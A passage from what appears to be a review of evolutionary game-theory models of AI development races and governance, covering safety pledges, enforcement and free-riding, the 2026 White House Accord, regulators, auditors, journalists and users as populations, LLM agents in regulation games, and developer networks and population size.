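| PS | Yes | Safe, punishes a rival that breaks the pledge | Unsafe |
| AU-in | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| AS-out | No | – | Safe |
| AU-out | No | – | Unsafe |

Pledges help because they reveal an honest refuser before the race begins. A PS or AS-in developer that meets AU-out plays Unsafe from the first round, so unlike CS it doesn't fall behind. The two tie, and each earns (1 − p_r)s/2. Ignoring ε, the pledger is then risk-dominant over AU-out when 1/2 exceeds (1 − p_r)s/2, or

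**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

This is exactly the boundary above which safety is better for all developers, so there is no dilemma zone between pledgers and honest refusers. There is also no over-regulation, because below the boundary developers refuse to pledge and nobody punishes them.

The barrier also disappears, because a lone pledger among refusers earns as much as they do, and two pledgers earn more. With 100 developers, β = 0.1, a prize worth 100 per round and a setback risk of 0.6, one pledger takes over from 99 refusers with a probability of about 0.10, while one AS developer would almost never do so. If pledging costs 1 per round even when the rival refuses, the pledger's probability falls to 0.05.

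In the simulations by Han and colleagues, AU-out is the most common strategy at low risk, PS at intermediate risk and AS-out at high risk. These outcomes match what gives developers the highest payoff in each zone. The success of AS-out is surprising, because a pledger plays Unsafe against it and reaches the prize first. By the risk-dominance rule, PS should do better than AS-out unless pledging is expensive, though the industry is safe whichever of the two prevails.

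Pledges do not protect outsiders from risks that developers are collectively happy to take. If outsiders lose as much as the developer, safety is better for society at risks between 0.17 and 0.33, but developers have no reason to pledge in that range. An unconditional sanction could work there, but a voluntary scheme fails because developers are free to refuse, which Han and colleagues count as an advantage of pledges.

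### How large the penalty must be

AU-in developers pledge to exploit rivals that keep their pledges. If nobody punishes them, they compete with AS-in developers as in the original race, and the boundary is still 0.78.

When an institution slows pledge-breakers by v, the effect depends mainly on whether v exceeds their speed advantage, s − 1. If v is smaller, a pledge-breaker still wins the prize but takes longer. With s = 2, a penalty of 0.5 moves the boundary for AS-in only from 0.83 to 0.78. Once v exceeds 1, the honest developer wins instead, and breaking the pledge fails at every level of risk. This would explain why Han and colleagues find that a penalty of 1 reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone more than a penalty of 0.5 does.

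A rival that does the punishing slows itself by u, so v − u must exceed s − 1. Han and colleagues compare u = 0.3 and v = 1 with u = v = 1. At s = 1.5, the first pair meets this condition but the second does not, and pledge-breakers can survive in the second case.

The model also assumes that everyone can see a broken pledge after one round. In reality it may take much longer, and how long the honest developer can afford to wait is easy to work out. A pledge-breaker that moves at speed s for T rounds and at s − v afterwards loses the race only if

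**T/W < 1 − (s − 1)/v.**

At s = 1.5 and v = 1, somebody must catch an unsafe developer before time W/2, where W is the time a safe developer needs to finish the race. At v = 0.6, the deadline is W/6. A thorough but slow audit may therefore protect nobody.

Early detection can make cheating unprofitable even if it is uncertain. Suppose an inspector catches a pledge-breaker at the start with probability q, and a caught developer loses the race. A lone pledge-breaker then earns (1 − q)(1 − p_r)s, while developers that keep their pledges earn 1/2. In the dilemma zone (1 − p_r)s is below 1, so a 50% chance of being caught is enough to make cheating unprofitable, and at a setback risk of 0.6, a 17% chance is enough.

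### Free-riding on enforcement

Punishing slows a developer down, so developers have an incentive to keep their own pledges and leave the punishing to others. Han and colleagues call AS-in, the strategy that does this, a second-order free-rider. As long as everyone keeps the pledge, AS-in and PS earn the same, and AS-in can replace PS by drift. No one is then left to punish developers who break the pledge. AS plays the same role in the model without pledges.

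How much damage this does depends on how well the sanction works. The next table applies the rare-mutation method to the five strategies (or to four, without PS, where rivals don't punish), with 100 developers, β = 0.1, s = 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.6. It gives the share of time that the whole industry spends in each state:

| Who punishes | Pledges kept | Pledges broken | Open refusal | Average payoff per round |
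|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 91% | 8% | 31 |
| Rivals, with u = v = 1 | 33% | 64% | 3% | 37 |
| The same, with pledges costing 1 per round | 73% | 14% | 13% | 45 |
| Rivals, with u = 0.3 and v = 1 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | 51 |
| An institution, with v = 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | 51 |

When a sanction lowers the punisher's payoff only slightly and the target's payoff a lot, free-riders (AS-in) hardly matter. They still let pledge-breakers in now and then, but a single punisher soon drives the pledge-breakers out. With a weak sanction (u = v = 1), a lone punisher among pledge-breakers earns less than they do and can't spread. This sanction would still keep the industry safe almost all the time if there were no free-riders, because pledge-breakers can't displace a population of punishers. Free-riding reduces the safe share to a third of the time.

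The third row shows that a small cost of pledging makes the industry safer. If everyone pledges and nobody complies, a developer that openly refuses saves the cost, so open refusal spreads, and genuine pledgers can then enter. If pledging is free, developers that pledge without complying have no such disadvantage and persist much longer. But the cost has to stay small. At 5 per round, genuine pledgers rarely spread among the refusers, and developers keep their pledges only about 1% of the time. Han and colleagues include the cost as a parameter but do not examine how results change with it.

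Institutional enforcement removes the free-riding problem by definition, since players no longer do the enforcing that AS-in avoids. Han and colleagues find that it gives results similar to those of peer enforcement, and conclude that pledges need one or the other. Their institution stands outside the race, always punishes when it should and pays nothing to do so. They suggest it would probably have to be international, because the developers are. The model leaves out a real regulator's costs and interests.

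### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a short document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

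- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and that keep them from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord set no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on board oversight is less firm. Each company "will aim to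 have" its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The pledge model suggests three conditions to compare with this text:

| Condition | In the pledge model | In the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Rivals or an institution see a broken pledge after one round | Partly met: outside auditors, who report to the company's own board |
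| Penalty | Slows the pledge-breaker enough to cost it the race | Not met: no stated consequences |
| Participation | Not everyone has to join, because pledgers are free to race against refusers | Six companies, with no release if others race |

Of the model's conditions, the Accord comes closest to meeting verification, since an outside auditor is more reliable than a company's own word. But in the model the information has to reach someone who can act against the pledge-breaker, and a board committee can only correct its own company. A pledge-breaker also has to be caught well before the race ends, and Stan notes that the companies have a deadline for hiring auditors but the auditors have none for finishing their work. The signatories also have no common definition of playing Safe yet. The minimum standards due in January are internal to each company, so two companies could both pass their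 audits while taking very different precautions. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which could lead to a common definition.

The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the Accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves room for a penalty later. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a sentence saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Indirect penalties are possible in the meantime. Han and colleagues mention insurers, and government programmes against deceptive business practices, as ways to enforce voluntary rules. A company caught breaking a public promise might also lose customers. In the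 model, any of these penalties would matter only if it slowed the company down by more than cutting corners sped it up.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*), and all six signatories are US companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In the pledge model, incomplete participation does little harm, because a pledge binds two developers to each other and lapses if either refuses. Under the Accord, by contrast, each company makes its promise whatever its competitors do, so a signatory that keeps its word against a faster outsider is in the position of an AS developer, which gets nothing in a short race. A promise that applied only among signatories would be closer to the model, but it would let them race against everyone else.

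The first row of the enforcement table, where 91% of the time everyone has pledged and nobody complies, assumes that precautions slow a developer by a third and that only the race matters, so this comparison doesn't predict that the companies will break their promises. If the Accord's controls slow a company much less than that, a small penalty could be enough to make it comply. At s = 1.2, which corresponds to OpenAI's estimate of monitoring overhead, an institution would have to slow a pledge-breaker by just over 0.2, or about a sixth of its speed.

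## Regulators, users and the media as further populations

A real regulator has a budget and may prefer not to monitor developers, unlike the institution in the pledge model, which operates at no cost. Several models therefore treat regulators as another population whose members copy their most successful peers, and some also model users and journalists this way.

### Copying within each population

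*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, developers and regulators as three populations of 100. Each game involves one user, one developer and one regulator, drawn at random. The user either trusts and uses the AI system (T) or refuses it (N). The developer either complies with safety rules (C) or doesn't (D), and the regulator either enforces them (C) or doesn't (D). Three letters, in the order user, developer, regulator, describe a state in which all members of each population play the same strategy. In TDD, for example, all users trust the system, no developer complies with the rules and no regulator enforces them.

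The payoffs are:

- A user who trusts gets b_U from safe AI and ε·b_U from unsafe AI, where ε is negative if unsafe AI does the user more harm than good. A user who refuses gets 0.
- A developer gets b_P if the user trusts, and safety costs it c_P. An unsafe developer pays a fine u if the user trusts and the regulator enforces.
- A regulator gets b_R whenever the user trusts, for instance from a tax on sales. Enforcement costs it c_R, plus v for each fine.

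At each step, one actor compares its payoff with that of a random member of its own population and may copy it under the Fermi rule. Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who are safe and z the share of regulators who enforce. The payoff leads are then:

trusting over refusing: b_U·[y + ε(1 − y)]

safe over unsafe: u·x·z − c_P

enforcing over not enforcing: −c_R − v·x·(1 − y)

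No lead depends on the mix within the actor's own population, because developers, for example, never play against developers. When mutation is rare, the other two populations stay uniform while a new strategy spreads or dies out, so its lead d stays constant. Every γ in the formula for the fixation probability is then exp(−βd), and the sum simplifies to

ρ = [1 − exp(−βd)] / [1 − exp(−βZd)].

With β = 0.1 and Z = 100, the fixation probability is 0.095 for a payoff lead of 1, 0.01 for no lead and 0.00035 for a deficit of 0.5. A single population therefore has no tipping point of its own. The model also leaves out the race between developers, as Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge.

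The chain has eight uniform states. A mutation is equally likely in each population, so a mutation moves the chain to a given neighbouring state with probability ρ/3. Each takeover changes only one letter, so getting from NDD to TCC takes at least three takeovers.

### Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers

Regulators get a lower payoff from enforcing than from not enforcing, whatever users and developers do, so they stop enforcing and developers stop complying. A heavier fine doesn't change this, because no regulator imposes it. Alalawi and colleagues set all three benefits to 4, u to 1.5, and v and c_P to 0.5. With c_R = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the populations spend 99% of the time in TDD, where users trust, developers don't comply and regulators don't enforce. If ε is −0.1 instead, users refuse as well, and the populations spend 96% of the time in NDD.

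The first remedy is a government reward, b_fo, for each unsafe developer that a regulator catches. If b_fo exceeds v + c_R, regulators do better by enforcing when developers are unsafe and users trust. They still do better by not enforcing when developers are safe, because there is nobody to catch. The populations therefore cycle. Regulators begin to enforce, developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing, and developers become unsafe again.

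The next table gives the long-run shares for ε = 0.2 and c_R = 0.5. The last column gives the shares under the second remedy, conditional trust.

| State | No reward | Reward of 5 | Conditional trust, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCC: safe and enforced | under 0.1% | 38% | over 99% |
| TCD: safe, not enforced | 1% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| TDC: unsafe, enforced | under 0.1% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| TDD: unsafe, not enforced | 99% | 6% | under 0.1% |

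With the reward, developers are safe about 75% of the time. Even an unlimited reward would raise this only to 78%, because a larger reward speeds up only the step from TDD to TDC, which is already the fastest in the cycle.

In infinite populations where all users trust, developers and regulators also cycle. The equations give a family of closed loops whose size depends on the starting point, not the stable limit cycle that Alalawi and colleagues describe. Averaged over any loop, the share of unsafe developers is c_R/(b_fo − v), and the share of regulators who enforce is c_P/u. The first expression doesn't include the fine, so a heavier fine doesn't change the average share of unsafe developers and only lowers the average share of regulators who enforce. In the finite populations, however, a heavier fine helps somewhat because developers respond faster once regulators enforce.

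The reward mostly fails if unsafe AI harms users. At ε = −0.1 and a reward of 5, users refuse the technology about 90% of the time, and without users, regulators catch no one and earn no reward. It also fails if enforcement is expensive. At c_R = 5, a reward of 5 doesn't cover the regulator's costs, and with ε = 0.2 the state is still TDD over 98% of the time.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

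For the second remedy, the regulators' reputations are public, and users who trust do so only if their regulator enforces. A lax regulator then loses its income from adoption, so its lead from enforcing becomes

−c_R + b_R·x + (b_fo − v)·x·(1 − y).

If all users trust conditionally and all developers are safe, this equals b_R − c_R. TCC is stable when c_R is below b_R and c_P is below u. With c_R = 0.5 and no reward, the populations are in TCC over 99% of the time for both ε = 0.2 and ε = −0.1.

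When c_R is 5, which exceeds the regulator's income of 4, the remedy fails. With a reward of 5 and ε = 0.2, the state is TCC only 17% of the time, and nobody uses AI about two-thirds of the time. Users earn an average of about 0.8 per game, roughly what they would get from trusting everyone and using unsafe AI. Without the reward, regulators almost never enforce, so conditional users get practically nothing.

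The model with conditional trust leaves out users who trust regardless of the regulator's record. When all regulators enforce, such users earn exactly as much as conditional ones, so they can take over by drift. Regulators then have no reason to enforce. Unconditional trusters thus weaken enforcement in the same way as developers who keep their pledges but leave the punishing to others. If users can choose among unconditional trust, conditional trust and refusal, with c_R = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and no reward, the populations again spend about 99% of the time in a state where AI is trusted, unsafe and unregulated. At ε = −0.1, where users lose by trusting an unsafe developer, AI is safe, regulated and in use just over half of the time, and users refuse it about a third of the time.

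### Paying auditors

Governments could also leave the checking to private firms. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a proposal called regulatory markets, in which a government sets targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them. Each company in the race game can always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or play Safe only if it sees that its regulator is of high quality. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6 but costs 1 more to run than a low-quality one, which catches none.

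The government pays regulators in one of two ways. A bounty goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe company. A vigilant payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if it discovers unsafe behaviour that the regulator missed. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

| Companies' strategy | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
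|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, low-quality regulators earn more than high-quality ones in every row of the table. A bounty above 1.67 would attract high-quality regulators to an unsafe industry, but they would lose money as soon as companies responded by becoming safe. Bova and colleagues conclude that bounties leave companies as unsafe as they would be without the market.

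The vigilant payment takes effect in the bottom row, where a regulator keeps the money only if it is good enough to deter its companies. If a low-quality regulator catches nobody, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of quality. The scheme is weak in the top row, where companies are safe whichever regulator they face. A low-quality regulator earns more there, so regulatory quality falls and unsafe companies can return. This is one reason some regulators in the dilemma zone remain low-quality.

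A payment above about 2.8 would make high quality worthwhile even among companies that are always unsafe. Bova and colleagues advise against paying that much, because regulators would then also slow companies down where the risk is low. Similarly, they find that a detection rate of about 0.6 works best in their example, because a higher one can suppress risks worth taking. In both cases they measure welfare by what the companies earn, but they accept larger payments where AI does great harm to outsiders.

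Vigilant payments work only if the government can find out what its regulators missed. If it can't, high-quality and low-quality regulators both keep the payment, and low-quality regulation is again more profitable.

### Journalists who investigate

Conditional trust requires somebody to tell users whom to trust. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add a fourth population of commentators, such as journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can pay c_I to investigate and give a correct recommendation. Without investigating, it makes a wrong one with probability p_w. A correct recommendation earns it b_I in reputation and a wrong one costs it c_w. If all users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

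c_I < p_w·(b_I + c_w).

The outcome depends on what commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, users avoid unsafe products and the developers who make them lose sales. Safe development is then stable without a regulator, as long as commentators gain on net from investigating and safety costs less than the revenue from adoption (c_P < b_P). If commentators always investigate and c_R is 0.5, the other three populations spend 99% of their time in the state where users trust, developers build safely and regulators don't enforce.

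If commentators investigate regulators instead, safe development still requires the conditions for conditional trust, with c_R below b_R and c_P below u, and commentators must also gain more from investigating than it costs them. Investigating developers is therefore more robust, provided outsiders can find out what a developer does. Balabanova and colleagues use the same cost for both kinds of investigation, although a regulator's record may be much easier to examine than an AI company's.

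The accuracy of commentators who don't investigate has two opposite effects. When they are often right, they have less reason to investigate, but developers also have more reason to be safe. For an unregulated developer, the lead from being safe is (1 − 2p_w)·b_P − c_P if nobody investigates. With b_I = 5, c_w = 1, b_P = 4 and c_P = 0.5:

| Wrong without investigating | Highest investigation cost worth paying | Safe developers' lead if nobody investigates |
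|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Commentators who are right more than about 56% of the time can thus keep development safe without investigating anything. In the paper's main examples, uninvestigated recommendations are right only half the time (p_w = 50%), so investigation is essential. At the higher of the two costs considered, c_I = 5, b_I and c_w have to add up to more than 10. Balabanova and colleagues find that factual reporting collapses and unsafe development grows when both are low. The model doesn't explain how commentators could be right without investigating. If they rely on colleagues who do investigate, their accuracy would disappear once those colleagues stopped.

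### Trust as checking less often

In all these models a user decides once whether to trust. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, have the same user and developer meet for ten rounds and define trust as checking less often. There are five user strategies:

- Always use the AI, without checking.
- Never use it.
- Tit-for-tat: check every round, and use the AI only if the developer was safe in the previous round.
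- Trusting: play tit-for-tat until three safe rounds in a row, then keep using the AI and check only a quarter of the time.
- Distrusting: play tit-for-tat until three unsafe rounds in a row, then stay away and check only a quarter of the time.

With a safe developer, a trusting user makes 4.75 checks on average where a tit-for-tat user makes ten.

Users who check give developers a strong incentive to be safe. If adoption is worth 4 per round to the developer and safety costs 0.5 per round, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from a user who checks. An unsafe developer sells to that user only once, which averages at most 0.4 per round over the ten rounds.

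But when developers are safe, users who never check do better than those who do, because each check lowers a user's payoff. With β = 0.1 and 100 users, one user who never checks takes over a population of trusting users with probability 0.015 if a check lowers the payoff by 0.2, and 0.047 if it lowers it by 1. Chance alone would give 0.01. Users therefore keep checking for longer when checks lower their payoff less, but not permanently, and once nobody checks, only a fine can keep developers safe.

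In infinite populations, Bashir and colleagues find three simple stable outcomes. Unsafe AI that nobody uses is stable if unsafe AI harms users. Unsafe AI that everybody uses is stable if it still benefits them and the fine is below the cost of safety. Safe AI that everybody uses is stable if the fine exceeds the cost of safety. This last condition doesn't depend on checking because, in the model, the fine applies to every unsafe system in use, whether or not anyone has checked it. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe AI needs both adequate fines and affordable checks, but under their stability conditions an adequate fine is enough to keep an already safe industry safe.

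Checking matters most when fines are too low to deter unsafe development. In simulations with a fine of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, all developers become safe if the cost of checking is low. When checking costs 0.5, safety and adoption rise and fall in cycles, and when it costs 1, developers end up unsafe and users leave.

Bashir and colleagues repeated the analysis with Q-learning, in which each actor learns from its own payoffs instead of copying others. Users occasionally try every strategy, so a few are always checking, which helps sustain safe development. Safe development persisted at higher checking costs than under imitation with rare mutation. In the standard setting, safe development collapsed when a check cost 2. With ten times as much exploration, 56% of developers were still safe at that cost. With learning four times as fast, however, all developers were unsafe at a cost of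 1.5.

### AI products that compete for users

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models users choosing between two AI products. One seeks approval and always leaves users feeling that it has done what they asked. The other runs an internal audit, weighs the harm each request might do, and sometimes modifies or refuses it. Users in a finite population imitate one another according to a Fermi rule. Imitation is more plausible among users than among companies, since people often choose software on others' recommendation.

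The audited product is less convenient, so it can spread only if users learn about the harm the other one does. The model assumes that:

- users can tell afterwards when a product didn't really do what they asked;
- they tell one another, widely enough for patterns to emerge;
- the community's record of harm only ever grows;
- everyone hears a similar mix of experiences;
- a shared resource, such as money or patience, runs down and never recovers.

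Users also differ in how readily they pay attention to others' experience, and the results depend on how that readiness is distributed. For several long-tailed distributions, Lewis-Sandy finds a critical level of adoption above which the audited product almost certainly takes over and below which the community drifts back to the approval-seeking one. The community must also reach that level before the resource runs out, which limits how large the community can be. Its size is the number of people who judge independently, so a large group that repeats the same few stories counts as small. A proof checker verified the algebra, but the estimates of how long it takes to cross the critical level rest on explicit assumptions.

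The audited product can win the market without doing good. Its audit ensures that each action scores no worse than refusing or simply complying, but the score uses the audit's own weights for different harms. Suppose the audit gives two harms weights of 3 and 1, while the community would give them 1 and 3. An action that reduces the first harm by 2 and increases the second by 1 improves the audit's score by 5 but makes the community worse off by 1. Lewis-Sandy therefore adds assumptions that keep the two sets of weights close enough. Where these assumptions fail, a community that has fully adopted the audited product is stuck with a harmful one. It stays stuck only if nobody ever tries the alternative again, so even rare experiments would make the situation temporary.

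### Results that depend on one payoff

In the models of regulators, auditors and commentators, oversight lasts only if the overseer still gains from it when developers are behaving well. Rewards for catching unsafe developers do not sustain oversight in any of the three models, because overseers earn nothing from them once developers are safe. Conditional trust, vigilant payments and a reputation for accuracy can all still benefit the overseer at that point. In these models, oversight must also be a small burden for whoever carries it out. These shared results are weaker evidence than independent findings would be, because Bova, Di Stefano and Han co-wrote all four papers on regulators, auditors, media and checking, and the models share much of their payoff structure.

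Other conclusions depend on a single assumption. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models regulators, users and companies whose AI produces either true or false information. Any regulator that doesn't regulate suffers a fixed loss from misinformation and declining public trust, even if no company is producing misinformation. Regulating is therefore always the better choice if this loss plus the direct benefit of regulating exceeds the cost. In that case the cycle disappears and regulators always enforce, whereas in the model by Alalawi and colleagues they never do. Whether a fixed loss is the better assumption depends on whether anyone holds regulators responsible for not regulating when nothing has gone wrong.

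Companies in the model by Li and colleagues also earn no revenue from false information, even when users adopt it. The model's equations therefore imply that revenue and reputation can keep companies truthful without regulation, if users adopt their information. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that market incentives are not enough.

Conditional trust has a similar weakness. It motivates regulators because their income rises with adoption. A regulator with a fixed budget would lose nothing when users left and would have no reason to enforce the rules.

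### Language models in the regulation game

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the user, the developer and the regulator, with the payoffs of Alalawi and colleagues. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both of which first came out in 2024 and are far behind current models. All three players in a game ran on the same model and could not communicate. The main tendencies in single-round games were:

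| Setting | Evolutionary prediction | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional trust, cheap enforcement | Little enforcement without a large reward | Users mostly refuse, regulators often enforce | Similar to GPT-4o |
| Unconditional trust, costly enforcement | Unsafe, not enforced | Users mostly refuse | Trusted, safe and enforced |
| Conditional trust, cheap enforcement | Trusted, safe and enforced | Mostly as predicted | Refused, unsafe, not enforced |
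| Conditional trust, costly enforcement | Mostly unused | More trust and compliance than predicted | Refused, unsafe, not enforced |

The two models thus react to conditional trust in opposite ways. Buscemi and colleagues describe the agents as more pessimistic than the theory predicts, and hypothesize that training data taught them to distrust institutions. However, pessimism can't explain all of the agents' behavior. With unconditional trust and ε = 0.2, a user gets 4 from safe AI, 0.8 from unsafe AI and nothing from refusing. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused at this setting when enforcement was costly, although no belief about the other players would make refusing the better choice.

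Over ten rounds with unconditional trust, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while its users trusted little throughout. Players run by Mistral Large cooperated less at first and then recovered. Giving one player a personality, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, led mostly to refusal and unsafe development in both models, though the theory predicts safe AI almost all the time in that setting.

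Balabanova and colleagues had the same two models play the four-player game, which includes commentators. Several results matched the theory. Commentators investigated when the benefit to their reputation was high enough. When they watched the developers, regulators rarely enforced and developers were mostly safe. When commentators watched the regulators instead, developers were less safe than predicted. In the prompt printed in the paper, "Option A" is the cooperative choice for every player, so a model that simply prefers the first option would look cooperative.

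As in the race experiments, none of these agents copied a more successful one. The results show how two older models respond to a payoff table, and the choice of model often mattered more than the policy being tested.

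## Developers that are few, unequal and able to plan ahead

Most models so far assume that developers are equally important, that any of them may meet any other, that they copy whoever earns more, and that the game goes on forever. Many calculations also assume a hundred developers. But the companies that lead AI development are few and very unequal, and they employ people to work out what their rivals will do next.

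### Large and small developers

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the race model on networks. Each developer races only against the developers it has links to, and copies only them. Its payoff is the sum of what it earns in all its races. They compared three kinds of population:

- 100 developers who all race against one another;
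- 1,024 developers on a square lattice, each with four neighbours;
- 1,000 developers on a scale-free network, where most have only a few links but a few "hubs" have very many, with an average of four.

Developers were either Always Safe (AS) or Always Unsafe (AU). Their initial strategies were assigned at random, and they copied one another with β = 1. For the scale-free networks, the researchers averaged 25 runs on each of ten networks of each type.

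Results on the lattice were almost the same as in the population where everyone meets. On scale-free networks, unsafe development was much less common in the dilemma zone of the short race, especially when a developer's neighbours were often neighbours of each other. At the low-risk end of the zone, the network made little difference.

Hubs matter because competition between them favours the strategy that gives the highest payoff when everyone shares it, which is Safe throughout the dilemma zone. In the short race with a setback risk of 0.5, for example, a safe developer earns 51 against a safe rival and 1.8 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 75.6 against a safe rival and 38.25 against an unsafe one. A safe hub with 40 links and only five safe neighbours earns 318. An unsafe developer with four links can earn at most 302, so it is likely to copy the hub, and each neighbour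 that does so raises the hub's payoff. Neighbours also copy an unsafe hub, but each one that does so lowers the hub's payoff from their race from 75.6 to 38.25. Once all their neighbours have copied them, a safe hub with 40 links earns 2,040 and an unsafe one earns 1,530.

This depends on developers copying companies based on their total earnings. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the benefit of the network almost vanished. A safe hub then earns at most 51, and an unsafe neighbour can earn more. Competitors may well notice total earnings rather than earnings per link. But the model also treats every link as a separate race with its own prize, so a hub can win 40 prizes. This assumption fits companies that compete in many product markets better than it fits a single race to build the most powerful AI.

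The researchers then made some developers play Safe whatever they earned, starting with the best-connected, or hubs. In the dilemma zone of the short race, making the hubs play Safe sharply reduced unsafe development, and extending this to less connected developers added less. When every developer interacted with every other, making 10% of them play Safe had very little effect on the rest. In the long race, making only the largest hub play Safe, 0.1% of the population, led all the others to do so in most runs.

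The long-race result is less impressive than it sounds, because the planted safe hub removed an obstacle that the network had created. At the settings used, with a detection probability of 0.6 and a setback risk of 0.1, Safe earns more than Unsafe against both a safe rival (1.00 versus 0.86) and an unsafe one (2.04 versus 1.15), so imitation would spread safety without the network. On the network, an unsafe hub with 40 links earns at least 35 in total, while a safe developer with four links earns at most 8, so the hub's neighbours copy its strategy even though it earns less per race.

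Large developers can therefore influence the others in either direction. This gives a regulator with few staff a reason to start with the largest companies, but Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the real network looks like.

### Five developers instead of a hundred

The formulas for fixation hold for any number of developers, and a modeller can defend a large Z by counting research teams or countries instead of companies. If the companies are what matters, the results change a great deal. The next table uses the short race in which everyone meets, with a setback risk of 0.8, β = 0.1 and rare mutation:

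| Developers (Z) | One safe newcomer takes over | The same by pure chance | Share of time all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.20 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 51% |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.01 | practically 100% |

In the long run, a hundred developers are almost always safe but two are almost always unsafe, even with the same payoffs and copying rule. Han and colleagues see no need for regulation at a risk of 0.8, which lies in what they call the compliance zone, but that advice would be wrong for an industry of five.

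With two developers, the condition for strategy A to be more common than B reduces to π(A,B) > π(B,A), because the payoffs that each strategy earns against itself drop out. Copying can change a developer's behaviour only when the two behave differently, and at that point neither is earning the payoff for mutual safety. Raising that payoff from 51 to 5,000 would therefore make no difference. Copying depends only on which developer is earning more, even when both could gain by behaving alike.

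Even with five developers, a long-run share is of little use for predicting any one decade. If each developer reviews its policy once a month and one review in a thousand is an experiment, an unsafe industry stays unsafe for about 1,300 years on average and a safe one stays safe for about 230, which gives the 15% long-run share for safety.

### Do people copy success?

Experiments on imitation mostly use students playing for small sums, and their results conflict. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds in groups of 16, each person against four neighbours. Eighty of them could see their neighbours' actions and earnings, and the other 64 could see only the actions. People who copy success should behave differently in the two treatments.

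Cooperation fell from about 50% to about 30% within some ten rounds in both treatments, and its spread across individuals did not differ significantly between them. A closer analysis, however, found that seeing neighbours' earnings lowered the odds of cooperating by 28%. People also tended to switch to the move of a more successful neighbour, more so when the gap in earnings was larger, as the Fermi rule assumes. The regression overstates how certain the 28% is, because it treats 7,200 decisions as independent although they came from 144 people in nine groups who were reacting to one another.

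Other experiments also provide evidence against imitation. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people, some with fixed neighbours and some with neighbours who changed after each round. People revised their moves in the same way in both settings, but not as the most popular models assume. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* compared its participants with a simulation in which everyone copies the best-earning neighbour. The simulation ended with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, never with the level seen among the participants. More than 70% of the participants' moves were consistent with copying the best neighbour, but many of those matches would occur by chance because there were only two possible moves.

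The competing explanation is that people ignore earnings and respond to what their neighbours do and to their own last move. In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the opponent's last move was likewise the best-supported predictor of behaviour.

The evidence that best supports applying imitation to companies comes from a market game that Grujić and Lenaerts review. Players acting as competing firms copied when they could see how well their direct competitors were doing, and the size of the earnings gap mattered. AI companies watch their competitors closely, but they can see a rival's revenue and product launches more easily than how many precautions it skipped, so they may copy the wrong part of a successful company's conduct.

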